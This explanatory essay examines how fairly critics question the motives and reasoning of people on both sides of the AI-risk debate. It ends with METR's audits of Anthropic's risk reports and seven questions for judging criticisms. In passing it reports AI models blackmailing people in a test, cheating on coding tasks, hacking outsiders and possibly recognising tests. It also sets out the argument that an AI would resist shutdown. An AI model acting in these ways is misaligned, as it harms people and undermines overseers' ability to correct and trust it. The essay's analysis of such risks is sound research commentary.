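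A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, was tired of indirect criticism of the warnings. The reader did not count "You are biased" or "You are a homogeneous group" as object-level arguments, while allowing that the first might be true. The reader wanted critics to argue that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone this century, with a chance below 2%, say, or that nobody can do anything about it. Someone replied that critics may reject the practice of dividing the future into risks and putting numbers on them. The reader would count "here is a more pressing problem" as an object-level argument if the critic named the problem.

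The complaint is right about what would show that the danger is small. But people who cannot follow the technical arguments must decide whom to believe, and they may reasonably ask whether the experts all come from one small group.

### The comparison with religion

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the warnings in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). About half of the talk disputes the claims themselves. He said, for example, that Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier, so a brilliant machine might not be able to control people. He then turned to what he called the outside view. In his example, people in funny robes come to your door and argue that a UFO will arrive in two years. You can't fault the argument, but you can tell from everything else about them that this is a cult.

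Cegłowski thought belief in superintelligence looked much the same. In his account, the AI is all-knowing and all-powerful, and is either benevolent or the Devil. Believers feel they have to act now, and they need money. He also counted four ways superintelligence offers people immortality, from medical nanotechnology to a backup copy kept by whoever is running our simulated universe. Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) also connects Silicon Valley's hopes for AI with a wish to escape death.

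The most serious part of the talk is about Cegłowski himself. He had learned from late-night radio programmes about UFOs that he was very easily persuaded, and he suspected that clever people could argue him into anything. A convincing argument is weak evidence for someone like that. Suppose he first gives the claim a 1% chance, because most predictions that the world is about to be transformed have failed. Suppose also that clever advocates would convince him with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Being convinced should then raise his estimate only to about 1.5%. A better judge of arguments, who would be convinced with probability 0.05 if the claim is false, should go from 1% to about 15%.

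The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered the talk point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI accepts that a crankish appearance is evidence, but holds that it matters little to someone who has heard good arguments. Many people had wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost their money. MIRI also wanted criticisms to work better against false claims than against true ones. Insults work equally well against a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, while the criticism that a claim implies 0 = 1 works only against the second.

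Much of the resemblance to religion fails this test, because people who had correctly identified a danger to everyone would also feel that they had to act now and would also ask for money. The promise of immortality is more likely to distort their reasoning, since people might believe in superintelligence because they want to live forever. But that wish should make them expect a friendly superintelligence. It doesn't explain why they expect superintelligence to kill them, or why they warn about terrorists and pathogens.

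Several of Cegłowski's other outside arguments are about what the belief does to people. He thought it made them grandiose and encouraged them to seize power before a machine could. If he was right, that is a good reason to keep them away from power, but it is not evidence about what AI will do. MIRI drew a comparison with Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, because people's opinion of his temperament would be a poor basis for setting the nuclear safety budget.

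### Money, marketing and science fiction

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, questions the financial motives of some people who warn about AI. He borrows economists' distinction between two groups who gained from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s: Baptists, who sincerely believed that drink was destroying society, and bootleggers, who made money by selling it illegally. Andreessen accepts that many people who warn about AI are Baptists who "really mean it", but he thinks bootleggers will use them to obtain regulations that protect large companies from competition. He adds that anyone paid by a university or think tank to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

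The AI researcher Andrew Ng lists more incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in the newsletter The Batch. He says that some entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger to interest investors, arguing that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. He also says that warnings are an easy way to get attention, and that he has seen people make mild statements, receive praise for them and become more alarmist over time.

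These incentives exist, but neither writer measures how much they affect what people say. Someone who already fears AI is more likely to take a job in AI safety, so paid experts could be unusually worried even if the pay never changed anyone's mind. Oostrom could separate the effect of funding from this kind of selection because she had trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. A similar test would compare what people said about AI before and after they took such jobs.

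The dates of some warnings about AI limit how far financial motives can explain them. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, when there was no AI industry for regulation to protect. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would tend to protect themselves, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which makes it hard to explain his warnings as advertising for its products.

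Marketing might still explain some companies' more recent statements. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. They also found no evidence that the warnings had caused the boom in investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry.

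Andreessen wrote that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives." His main argument against the danger is that AI is not alive, so it has no goals and is no more likely than a toaster to want to kill anyone. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* says that he offers nothing else on the issue itself and instead psychoanalyses people who are worried. Before turning to their arguments, he also suggested that some of them were bootleggers, which reverses the order Lewis's rule requires.

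His argument about goals is poor too. MIRI had explained in 2017 that a system will achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running, so it would have a reason to stop people from shutting it down even if it were not alive and nobody had given it a survival instinct.

Andreessen also called the movement an apocalypse cult. As evidence, he copied a definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, and inserted phrases about AI in brackets. With different insertions, much of the definition would fit his own essay, which says that AI could improve everything people care about if society lets it.

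Andreessen and Ng both associate the warnings with science fiction, and Andreessen traces the fear back through the *Terminator* films and *Frankenstein* to the myth of Prometheus. Such stories may explain why the idea of murderous machines is so familiar to the public, but they don't show whether it is true, just as Kekulé's dream didn't show whether he was right about benzene. Cegłowski had recommended the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem as a cure for bad science fiction. MIRI's reply quotes a 1959 novel by Lem in which a character predicts that rival military computers will keep demanding to be made bigger until people are their pawns.

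Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, invites readers to "decode the motives" of each camp from the words it uses. Its discussion of the "doomsayers" mentions the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and reports that Elon Musk wants to limit voting to parents. One reader asked what Musk's opinions on other subjects had to do with AI, and thought this looked like an attempt to discredit the concern by association. The essay also cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says that the dangers will not be sudden and that people will have time to change course. His objection addresses the third step of the argument, and its strength does not depend on Musk's opinions.

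Ng ends his list of incentives by admitting that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. He says this is why he usually argues about what a policy would do.

### Yudkowsky's past predictions

Someone's past predictions are better evidence than their supposed motives, because the predictions are on record. In 2022 Yudkowsky's post "Death with Dignity" treated it as almost certain that AI would soon kill everyone. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the post had a large effect on readers although it contained no significant new arguments. The critic concluded that readers were relying on Yudkowsky's judgment, and replied with a list of predictions he had got wrong or made too confidently. As a young man, for instance, he had expected nanotechnology to cause a catastrophe. In the early 2000s he was very confident that AI would quickly go from feeble to overwhelming,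 although the arguments for this still had large gaps.

The critic concluded only that Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers. The critic granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the danger for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments, but held that his record at least cancelled out that advantage. This conclusion is about how much to trust his estimates and doesn't affect whether his arguments are good.

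The examples on the list weren't a representative sample, as the critic partly admitted at the time by calling them cherry-picked. The critic later regretted not explaining that they were the ones that had come to mind, and said that the conclusion needed more support. A forecaster who makes thirty predictions with 90% confidence should expect to get about three wrong, and anyone who saw only those three would think the forecaster unreliable.

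Another researcher objected that everyone who breaks new ground has a mixed record, and that people with clean records have often never made a bold claim. The researcher considered Yudkowsky one of the best guides to which ideas to take seriously. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but said that his probabilities were a separate matter. Both can be right, because the first person to notice a danger may be excellent at identifying what others should investigate but poor at judging whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 99%.

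### Why one side has more arguments

A reader who compares only the arguments, ignoring everyone's motives and record, may still get a distorted picture. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who puts the chance of doom from AI at around 10%, thinks a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time finding arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has made the same effort to find arguments against.

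Members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared this to Christian apologetics, the defence of Christian doctrine. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so even a fair-minded newcomer will find that the defenders have an answer to every objection. Similarly, a neuroscientist who thinks the case for AI danger is nonsense will probably work on something else. If doubters had to spend years on their objections, those objections might be much more competitive.

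Sempere paraphrases enthusiasts as saying that each newcomer has a peculiar reason of their own for rejecting the danger, and that the enthusiasts can convince each one individually. An advocate who meets these objections in separate conversations never has to answer them all together. Suppose ten people each raise a different objection, and each objection independently has a 20% chance of being fatal. The advocate can truthfully tell each person that their objection probably fails, but there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds.

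Sempere also has some evidence about how people came to be persuaded. He was involved in a rationality camp for young people and worried that isolating them from their ordinary lives made them receptive to strange new ideas, whether or not the ideas were right. A co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which organised the camp until 2019, wrote after leaving that the centre had a usually hidden aim of "luring people into being scared about AI risk". An insider's account of one organisation is better evidence than Andreessen's general remarks about cults, though it comes from only one person. Sempere does not necessarily expect his experience to apply elsewhere, and he warns that he may be arguing against a worldview from 2016 to 2019 that nobody still holds.

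Selection of this kind makes winning arguments weaker evidence than it feels like to the people who win them, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. One of the forecasters remembered similar websites full of prepared answers to creationists, and the people who wrote those were right about evolution.

Another sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that so much criticism of the warnings is hostile or lazy because the two sides differ in motivation. People who think that everyone may die have a strong reason to organise, raise money and prepare careful answers. Most people who think the danger is remote lack that reason, so they read an article or two and move on. Those who do write at length are often angry, politically opposed or looking for something to laugh at. The sceptic concluded that people should not judge the issue by comparing the quality of the two sides' work, because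 the sceptical side's would be worse whether or not AI was dangerous. The more motivated side can also be correct, as it was about CFCs damaging the ozone layer.

This explanation is plausible, but if people can put every bad sceptical argument down to a lack of motivation, no number of bad arguments will ever count against scepticism. They should count for something, and how much depends on how hard people have looked for good ones. Suppose an undecided reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a really good objection would have appeared by now if the warnings are right, and a 30% chance if they are wrong but few people have looked for objections. Finding none should then raise her confidence in the warnings from 50% to 58%. If many able people have looked hard, the 30% becomes 80%, and finding none should raise her confidence to 83%.

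Lack of time was a better excuse for weak objections when the warnings didn't threaten anyone's interests. Since 2023, proposals to pause or regulate AI have given companies and investors a reason to look for good objections. Critics' lack of time also doesn't remove the flaws a reader finds in their arguments.

### The charge that nothing could prove the warnings wrong

The founders of the company Mechanize are among the critics with a strong reason to look for flaws, since they say they are often told that their work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. According to the book, AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will end up with alien preferences and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues object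 that the book supports this with parables and analogies, and that a theory with no testable predictions about present systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

Barnett and colleagues call the method theology because they think the theory is untestable, whereas Cegłowski's comparison with religion is a charge about motive. A critic needs evidence about the people who hold a theory to support a charge about their motives, but anyone can check a charge of untestability by asking what the theory rules out. Whether a theory is testable does not depend on whether the people who hold it are disinterested or fanatical. Barnett and colleagues would not call belief in a flat earth theological, for example, because it is a mistaken conclusion from things people observe. If their charge is correct, present evidence does not support the theory, but the theory could still be true.

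Barnett and colleagues also argue that the evidence goes against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. In November 2025 they wrote that millions of people used AI every day and rarely, if ever, caught it plotting to kill everyone, although the theory would most naturally lead one to expect such plotting. But a theory cannot fail a test and also be untestable. Barnett and colleagues suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpreted their old claims after the fact or had always kept them vague, and say that the result is the same. The results differ somewhat, because evidence counts against a theory that failed a test before its defenders reworded it, but does not count for or against one that was always too vague to test. To show that the theory failed a test, a critic would have to produce the earlier predictions.

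Yudkowsky and Soares cite behaviour by real systems, including a model that blackmailed people in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that bad humans behave this way, so the behaviour is better evidence of human drives than of alien ones. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the distinction hardly mattered, since a selfish human with superintelligence would be dangerous too.

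Another reader denied that MIRI deserved credit for predicting misbehaviour of this kind, because researchers had seen it long before. In a 1998 paper, researchers described a program that learned to ride in circles because they rewarded it for cycling towards a target but didn't penalise it for cycling away. A correct prediction supports a theory only if rival theories made the outcome less likely, and any researcher who knew the earlier work might have made the same prediction.

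Several readers defended the book's reliance on theory by arguing that some dangers will not appear until AI is very capable, so their absence from weaker systems proves nothing. This is a reasonable answer, but it also limits what counts as evidence of danger. If good behaviour in weaker systems is no evidence of safety because it is consistent with the theory, then bad behaviour is evidence of danger only if it was more likely under the theory than under the alternatives.

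The essay's other arguments are about how AI works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which nobody could have expected to produce creatures that love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only alter genes, while training adjusts every connection in the network, so training is more like raising a child. A forum reader answered that programmers make those adjustments with a simple scoring rule and understand few of the results, so they have very little fine control. Barnett and colleagues also expect a long period in which AI systems, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. They think people could correct mistakes during that time. Observing how AI develops can support or undermine either argument.

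One forum reader complained that the essay should have answered the best version of the case that AI is dangerous, wherever it appeared. Someone else replied that a version without alien preferences would no longer be Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Refuting the book therefore does not refute other arguments that AI is dangerous, including the one about misuse.

Other critics go through the argument's steps without accusing anyone of bad faith or bad science. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone but wishes that Yudkowsky and Soares had defended their unstated assumptions. Sempere doubts long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts. If an argument has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, there is only about a 33% chance that all five are right.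 Defenders answer that disaster could happen in many ways, and Soares has argued that breaking the question into steps biases the estimate downwards. Sempere would give some weight to both views, and disliked the pressure in his social circle to treat Soares's reply as final.

Andreessen had also asked what would falsify the warnings, and said the question went mostly unanswered. MIRI had partly answered it in 2017 by listing five propositions and saying it would be much more sympathetic to its critics if it stopped believing any of them. One is that AI could improve itself in a feedback loop, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. Researchers can measure how fast AI improves as it takes over more of the work of improving it. If the doubling times stay closer to years, MIRI will have to give up that belief.

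## What have attacks on the reasoning of AI developers and risk sceptics shown?

Critics have shown that many AI developers and risk sceptics have something to gain from what they say. They have rarely shown that these interests changed anyone's beliefs, and they have not shown that AI is dangerous. The most informative criticism came from outside auditors, who found one company's safety argument inadequate although they thought its conclusion was probably right.

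### Salaries, shares and status

People who build AI are often well paid, may own shares in their company and enjoy the status of working on something important. Critics say this leads them to play down the danger. Such interests are usually easy to document, but it is much harder to show how they affect anyone's thinking.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has filed to go public in the United States. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports an argument about the company between Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety campaigner, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Calvin listed nine concerns, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law, and a new safety policy that drops the company's earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control.

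Amodei answered by listing choices that had cost the company money, such as supporting a Californian AI safety law, putting strict biological safeguards on its models and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes.

Anyone can check most items on the two lists, but neither list shows why the company acted as it did. As Amodei pointed out, a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his examples too. A critic could attribute a company's support for a safety law to greed, as with Andreessen's bootleggers, but could also attribute its opposition to the same law to greed. If greed would explain both choices equally well, neither is evidence of greed. Critics also use money to explain opposite statements. Ng says that some entrepreneurs exaggerated the danger to attract investors, while the charge here is that developers play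 it down so that nobody stops them.

A critic could do better by collecting a company's mistaken statements and checking whether they tend to favour the company. One item on Calvin's list would belong in that collection. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals (goals its makers did not intend). It later walked back the letter. The mistake favoured Anthropic, as its interests would lead one to expect, but a single mistake may be innocent.

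Statements a company makes against its own interest are also relevant. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated screening that it had previously overlooked. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have been less likely to publish either fact.

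*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more carefully from financial motive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but do not stand to gain nearly as much as company employees from going faster. She concludes that companies and evaluators should publish the evidence, so that people with other incentives can interpret it for themselves and might strike a different balance between safety and speed. She does not conclude that the employees are wrong, and her proposal makes sense even if no employee's judgement has been distorted, because nobody outside the company can tell whether it has.

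### The "bitter pill"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect some readers to resist their conclusion because it is unpleasant. They argue that a world full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to fulfil an AI's strange purposes, so an AI would not happen to create such a world, just as people do not happen to keep a prime number of stones in their houses. They say they could end the chapter there, but that "this bitter pill is often hard for people to swallow."

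On LessWrong, enfascination (2025) objected in *Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise of IABI,ED?* that this dismisses disagreement as emotional avoidance. The writer thought Yudkowsky and Soares should either engage with readers as people able to understand them or admit that they were assuming the point without arguing for it.

Another member, Cole Wyeth, replied that no rule forbids pointing out that someone may be biased. Wyeth thought the passage was unusually honest, and said the more detailed arguments after it were meant to overcome the resistance. In response, enfascination said it was fine to expect some motivated disagreement, but that Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to expect no other kind and never mentioned that their own reasoning might be motivated.

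By Lewis's rule, Yudkowsky and Soares do fairly well. They give a reason for their claim before remarking on how people react to it, and then argue for it at greater length. They also say only that people "often" find the claim hard to accept, which allows that some readers reject it on other grounds. The remark still doesn't support the claim, because readers, like Freud's critics, may resist a conclusion simply because the argument for it is poor. Nor does it answer a reader who has a real objection, since it only offers an explanation of why they object.

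Wyeth asked which strong argument the book had failed to address, and enfascination left that for another discussion. A third member, Archimedes, got closer to the subject, and thought that human flourishing is almost by definition not the most efficient way to serve alien purposes, but that it's less clear the two are incompatible. On Archimedes's reading, the book's real argument is that flourishing is a small target that people are very unlikely to hit with their present understanding of AI.

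The comparison with stones shows why it matters how common good futures are among the things an AI might want. Roughly one in nine whole numbers near 10,000 is prime, so a builder who never thinks about primes will still use a prime number of stones in about one in nine houses of that size. If good futures were that common, ignoring them would be dangerous but not certain to end in disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires them to be far rarer, and readers' feelings about that claim are not evidence of whether it is true.

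### How small biases add up

Seth Herd's *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* applies the charge of bias to everyone in the debate. Herd studied the brain basis of bias before moving to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. He argues that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, can enter at five stages of thinking: choosing evidence, judging it, remembering it, and deciding which hypotheses to consider and which experts to trust. Each stage feeds the next, so he expects the effects to roughly multiply.

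Herd estimates that the effect at a single stage is often around 10%, though it can be larger when people choose evidence. He cites a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, in which the odds of people choosing material that agreed with their view were almost twice the odds of their choosing material that disagreed.

An example shows how such biases combine. Suppose a reader initially thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and half the articles about it support it while half oppose it. She reads twelve. Each favourable article should multiply her odds by 1.5, and each unfavourable one should divide them by 1.5. If she is biased in judging articles, she gives each favourable one 10% more weight than it deserves and each unfavourable one 10% less. If she is biased in choosing articles, she picks two favourable ones for every unfavourable one.

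| How she reads | Articles for and against | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses and judges fairly | 6 and 6 | 50% |
| Judges with a bias | 6 and 6 | 62% |
| Chooses with a bias | 8 and 4 | 84% |
| Chooses and judges with a bias | 8 and 4 | 89% |

The two biases multiply her odds by about 1.6 and 5.1 separately, and by about 8.2 together. She ends up nearly 90% confident although the evidence as a whole supports neither side.

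These figures depend on assumptions that may not hold outside the example. A 10% difference in how people rate an article on a questionnaire does not translate directly into a 10% difference in how much it changes their minds, and Herd calls the step from laboratory tasks to real research a guess. The calculation also assumes that both biases work in the same direction and that nobody corrects the reader. But researchers publish their conclusions, and their opponents have an incentive to look for the four articles they skipped. Some studies also find that people remember unwelcome arguments better than welcome ones, so memory does not always add to the problem.

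Some of what looks like bias may also be a reasonable use of earlier beliefs, as with the thermometer that shows 50°C. Herd says he gave more weight to such explanations as he researched his essay. Psychologists once thought that balanced evidence commonly strengthened people's existing views and that expertise made bias worse, but Herd reports that later work did not support either claim as a general rule. Expertise does not usually reduce bias either, because it helps people both correct their mistakes and defend them.

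Herd thinks bias matters most where direct evidence is scarce. An engineer who is too fond of her bridge design will learn of her mistake when a test beam breaks, but nobody has yet observed an AI that could overpower humanity. His point applies both to people who are nearly certain of disaster and to people who are nearly certain there will be none. He suggests that some may expect a bright future because they want one, while others may be attached to a theory, a group or an image of themselves as willing to face doom. He says he isn't telling anyone they are wrong.

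His argument gives people on both sides a reason to be less confident, but doesn't establish how much less. The reader of the twelve articles should return to 50% because the evidence in that example is stipulated to be balanced. In the dispute about AI, people also disagree about how the evidence divides. Each person can still look for what they skipped, which would help whichever way they were biased.

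### Academics, artists and "AI denialism"

Critics have also questioned the motives of people who doubt that AI is capable enough to be either very useful or very dangerous. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and other philosophers and students, including Joshua May, say that AI executives have probably come to believe their own publicity. They also say that academics, writers and artists who condemn AI accept weak arguments against it that they would normally reject, because AI threatens their income and status. In their account, others in the same circles repeat these arguments to show solidarity.

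Kumar and colleagues say that this does not refute the critics. They also point out that the critics are experts on the institutions AI may be damaging, just as the teacher in Alexander's example was an expert on schools. They therefore answer three common complaints: that AI is unreliable, that it harms the environment and that companies built it on stolen work.

Their reply on the environment shows that their diagnosis of the critics' motives matters little. They estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes a year. If those figures are right, giving up chatbots will barely reduce anyone's emissions, whatever the critics' motives. They concede that the industry's growth is a more serious worry, and it would be just as serious if a critic raised it because she feared for her job.

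Kumar and colleagues also offer some evidence for the diagnosis. Data centres have existed for decades, but people began to worry about their effect on the environment only after AI had become unpopular for other reasons. This timing would fit critics looking for arguments against AI, but it would also fit people starting to worry about an industry when it starts to grow quickly, and Kumar and colleagues report a projection that the environmental toll will double or triple within five years. A better test would compare how the same person treats similar cases. By Kumar and colleagues' figures, YouTube uses 100 times as much energy as all chatbots combined. A critic who knows this and condemns chatbots for their energy use, but has no objection to YouTube, would need to justify the difference.

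One criticism of people who call AI unreliable is that many of them have used only models that are several years out of date. This is more useful than remarks about fear or status because anyone can check it by asking a critic which model she used and when, and she can correct the problem in an afternoon by trying a current model. If she finds the same errors, her complaint becomes stronger.

Louis Rosenberg, chief executive of Unanimous AI, offers a cruder diagnosis in his Big Think article *The rise of AI denialism*. According to Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, he argues that society is entering the first stage of grief because people fear losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. He applies this to people who say that AI produces slop, that its rapid progress is ending or that the boom is a financial bubble.

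Richard Stevens, who wrote the reply, objects that Rosenberg confuses denialism, which means rejecting established facts, with denial, which is a way of coping with something painful. To show denialism, a critic has to identify an established fact and someone who rejects it, whereas showing denial takes evidence about that person's feelings. Stevens also says that Rosenberg names no one in the article who holds the views he condemns. Some readers will trust Stevens less because he works for the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, but they can see for themselves that the two words mean different things.

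Rosenberg also groups together claims that need different answers. Those who said that rapid progress was ending were wrong, since AI has kept improving quickly, but making a failed forecast is different from refusing to accept known facts. Whether investors have paid too much is a separate question. Railway shares could be a bad investment in the nineteenth century even though railways went on to change the world.

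### What Anthropic's staff expect by 2030

Most of these diagnoses are guesses about people nobody has surveyed, but for *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and American adults what they expect from AI. Of the staff who answered, 91% thought it would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

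According to a Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 members of the public and 1,334 staff answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The groups had similar opinions about what AI could already do but disagreed about how it would develop.

A critic might attribute the gap to bias, since employees of an AI company would like its products to succeed. But the employees may know something that the public does not. People who already expected rapid progress may also be more likely to join an AI company and to answer a survey about AI progress.

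Self-selection could explain the whole gap. If people who expect a Nobel-level discovery were about sixteen times as likely as others to join Anthropic and answer the survey, 39% of the public would become 91% of the respondents without anyone changing their mind. A ratio that large is plausible because the company employs a tiny and unusual fraction of the population, and few people who think AI is overrated would apply to build it. Researchers could test this by comparing employees' forecasts from before and after they joined, as with people who take jobs in AI safety, and by surveying people who turned down a job offer.

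There is some reason to think that knowledge plays a part. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, so staff see the technology at work far more than most people do. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as those employees took up new AI tools. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public told Sacher and colleagues that a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI. Those are people's own estimates, and timing the tasks could show whether the staff are really faster or only more enthusiastic.

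If knowledge explains the gap, people elsewhere who use AI just as heavily but own no shares in an AI company should have similar expectations. Employees with more shares should expect faster progress than colleagues who do the same work and have fewer if money explains it. The second comparison could mislead, because early employees usually have more shares and may have joined early because they expected faster progress.

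One result counts a little against the charge that developers play down the harm. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar in both groups. If staff were making excuses for their industry, one might expect them to predict rapid automation but deny that it would put people out of work, and on average they did not do so. However, the result concerns unemployment, not extinction, and the company conducted the survey itself.

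The gap between insiders and the public extends beyond Anthropic. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described surveys in which AI experts were far more optimistic about AI than the American public. Something peculiar to Anthropic is therefore less likely to explain it, but the surveys do not show whether the gap comes from bias or knowledge, since experts elsewhere may also have chosen their field because they believed in it and may profit from it.

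By 2030 it should be clearer which group forecast better, provided that someone settles what counts as a Nobel-level discovery. Even if the staff turn out to be right, that might be because they were well informed, or because they would have been enthusiastic anyway and happened to be right.

### Auditing an argument whose conclusion may be right

An auditor can examine the reasoning behind a company's claim without guessing at anyone's motives. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, but they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

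These verdicts are compatible because they answer different questions. The reviewers attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less to the company's safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, but anyone who accepted Anthropic's conclusion for Anthropic's reasons might expect the next, more capable model to be just as safe.

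Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. An assessment that would come out as "low" whether the risk was low or high is not evidence that the risk is low.

Criticism this specific is easier when the argument has identifiable steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case as numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. One claim is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that the company doesn't know about. The company supports this claim with its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of how they behave.

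An auditor can ask whether these four supports are really separate. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that a model has a hidden problem of this kind, and each support is half as likely to look reassuring if the problem exists as if it doesn't. Four independent supports would reduce the chance to about 1.5%. If the same blind spot affected all four, they would count only once, like Goldman's experts who copy a guru, and the chance would be about 11%. The report lists one possible blind spot among its limitations. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could affect both the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones. Even without knowing whether the model has a hidden problem, the auditor can see that the company should find out how far its supports overlap.

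An audit can also find that a conclusion has too little evidence behind it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this claim, because the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. This criticism is more useful than saying that employees are biased, because the company can respond by surveying more people or measuring what the models can do.

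METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and considered separately whether the company had supplied enough information, whether its analysis was rigorous and where the reviewers disagreed with it. Each kind of fault has a different remedy, since disclosing more can fix a lack of information but not a bad inference.

Auditors also have interests and blind spots, and they work under conditions that companies help set. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They called their work "relatively lightweight" because it relied only on the company's internal report.

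METR had much more access for a study it published in November, but readers saw less of what it found. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In an accompanying paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

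Outsiders have to take much of that on trust. Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence partly because a company could otherwise hire friendly evaluators without anyone knowing. Where METR could not publish the evidence, it included a table of the important items it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see which conclusions depend on METR's word.

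## How can a reader tell a fair criticism from an evasion?

Criticism of someone's reasoning is fair when the critic relies on evidence that readers can check and concludes no more than that evidence supports. It becomes an evasion when the critic offers it instead of answering the arguments and treats the matter as closed. METR's auditors were fair to Anthropic. They named the weak steps in the company's case and still said that its conclusion was probably right.

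### Seven questions to ask

A reader can ask these questions about any criticism of how people came to hold a view:

1. What does the critic conclude? A reason to rely less on someone's word is not a reason to think that the claim is false.
2. What evidence supports the story about causes? Anyone can invent a motive for either side, so a record or a measurement (two of Alexander's exceptions) is worth far more than a guess.
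3. Would the same process have led people to the belief if it were false? If it would have done so just as often, their belief is no evidence.
4. Can the critic show the bias without assuming that the view is wrong? If not, each side can use the same argument against the other, which was the strength of Plantinga's reply to Freud.
5. Does the charge apply to the critic too? If it does, both sides may need to be less confident, but nobody has a new reason to prefer the critic's view.
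6. What remains of the case once nobody takes anyone's word for anything? A speaker's motives do not affect data and calculations that a reader can check, although they may affect what the speaker left out.
7. What observation would count against the diagnosis? A critic who treats denial as confirmation cannot name one.

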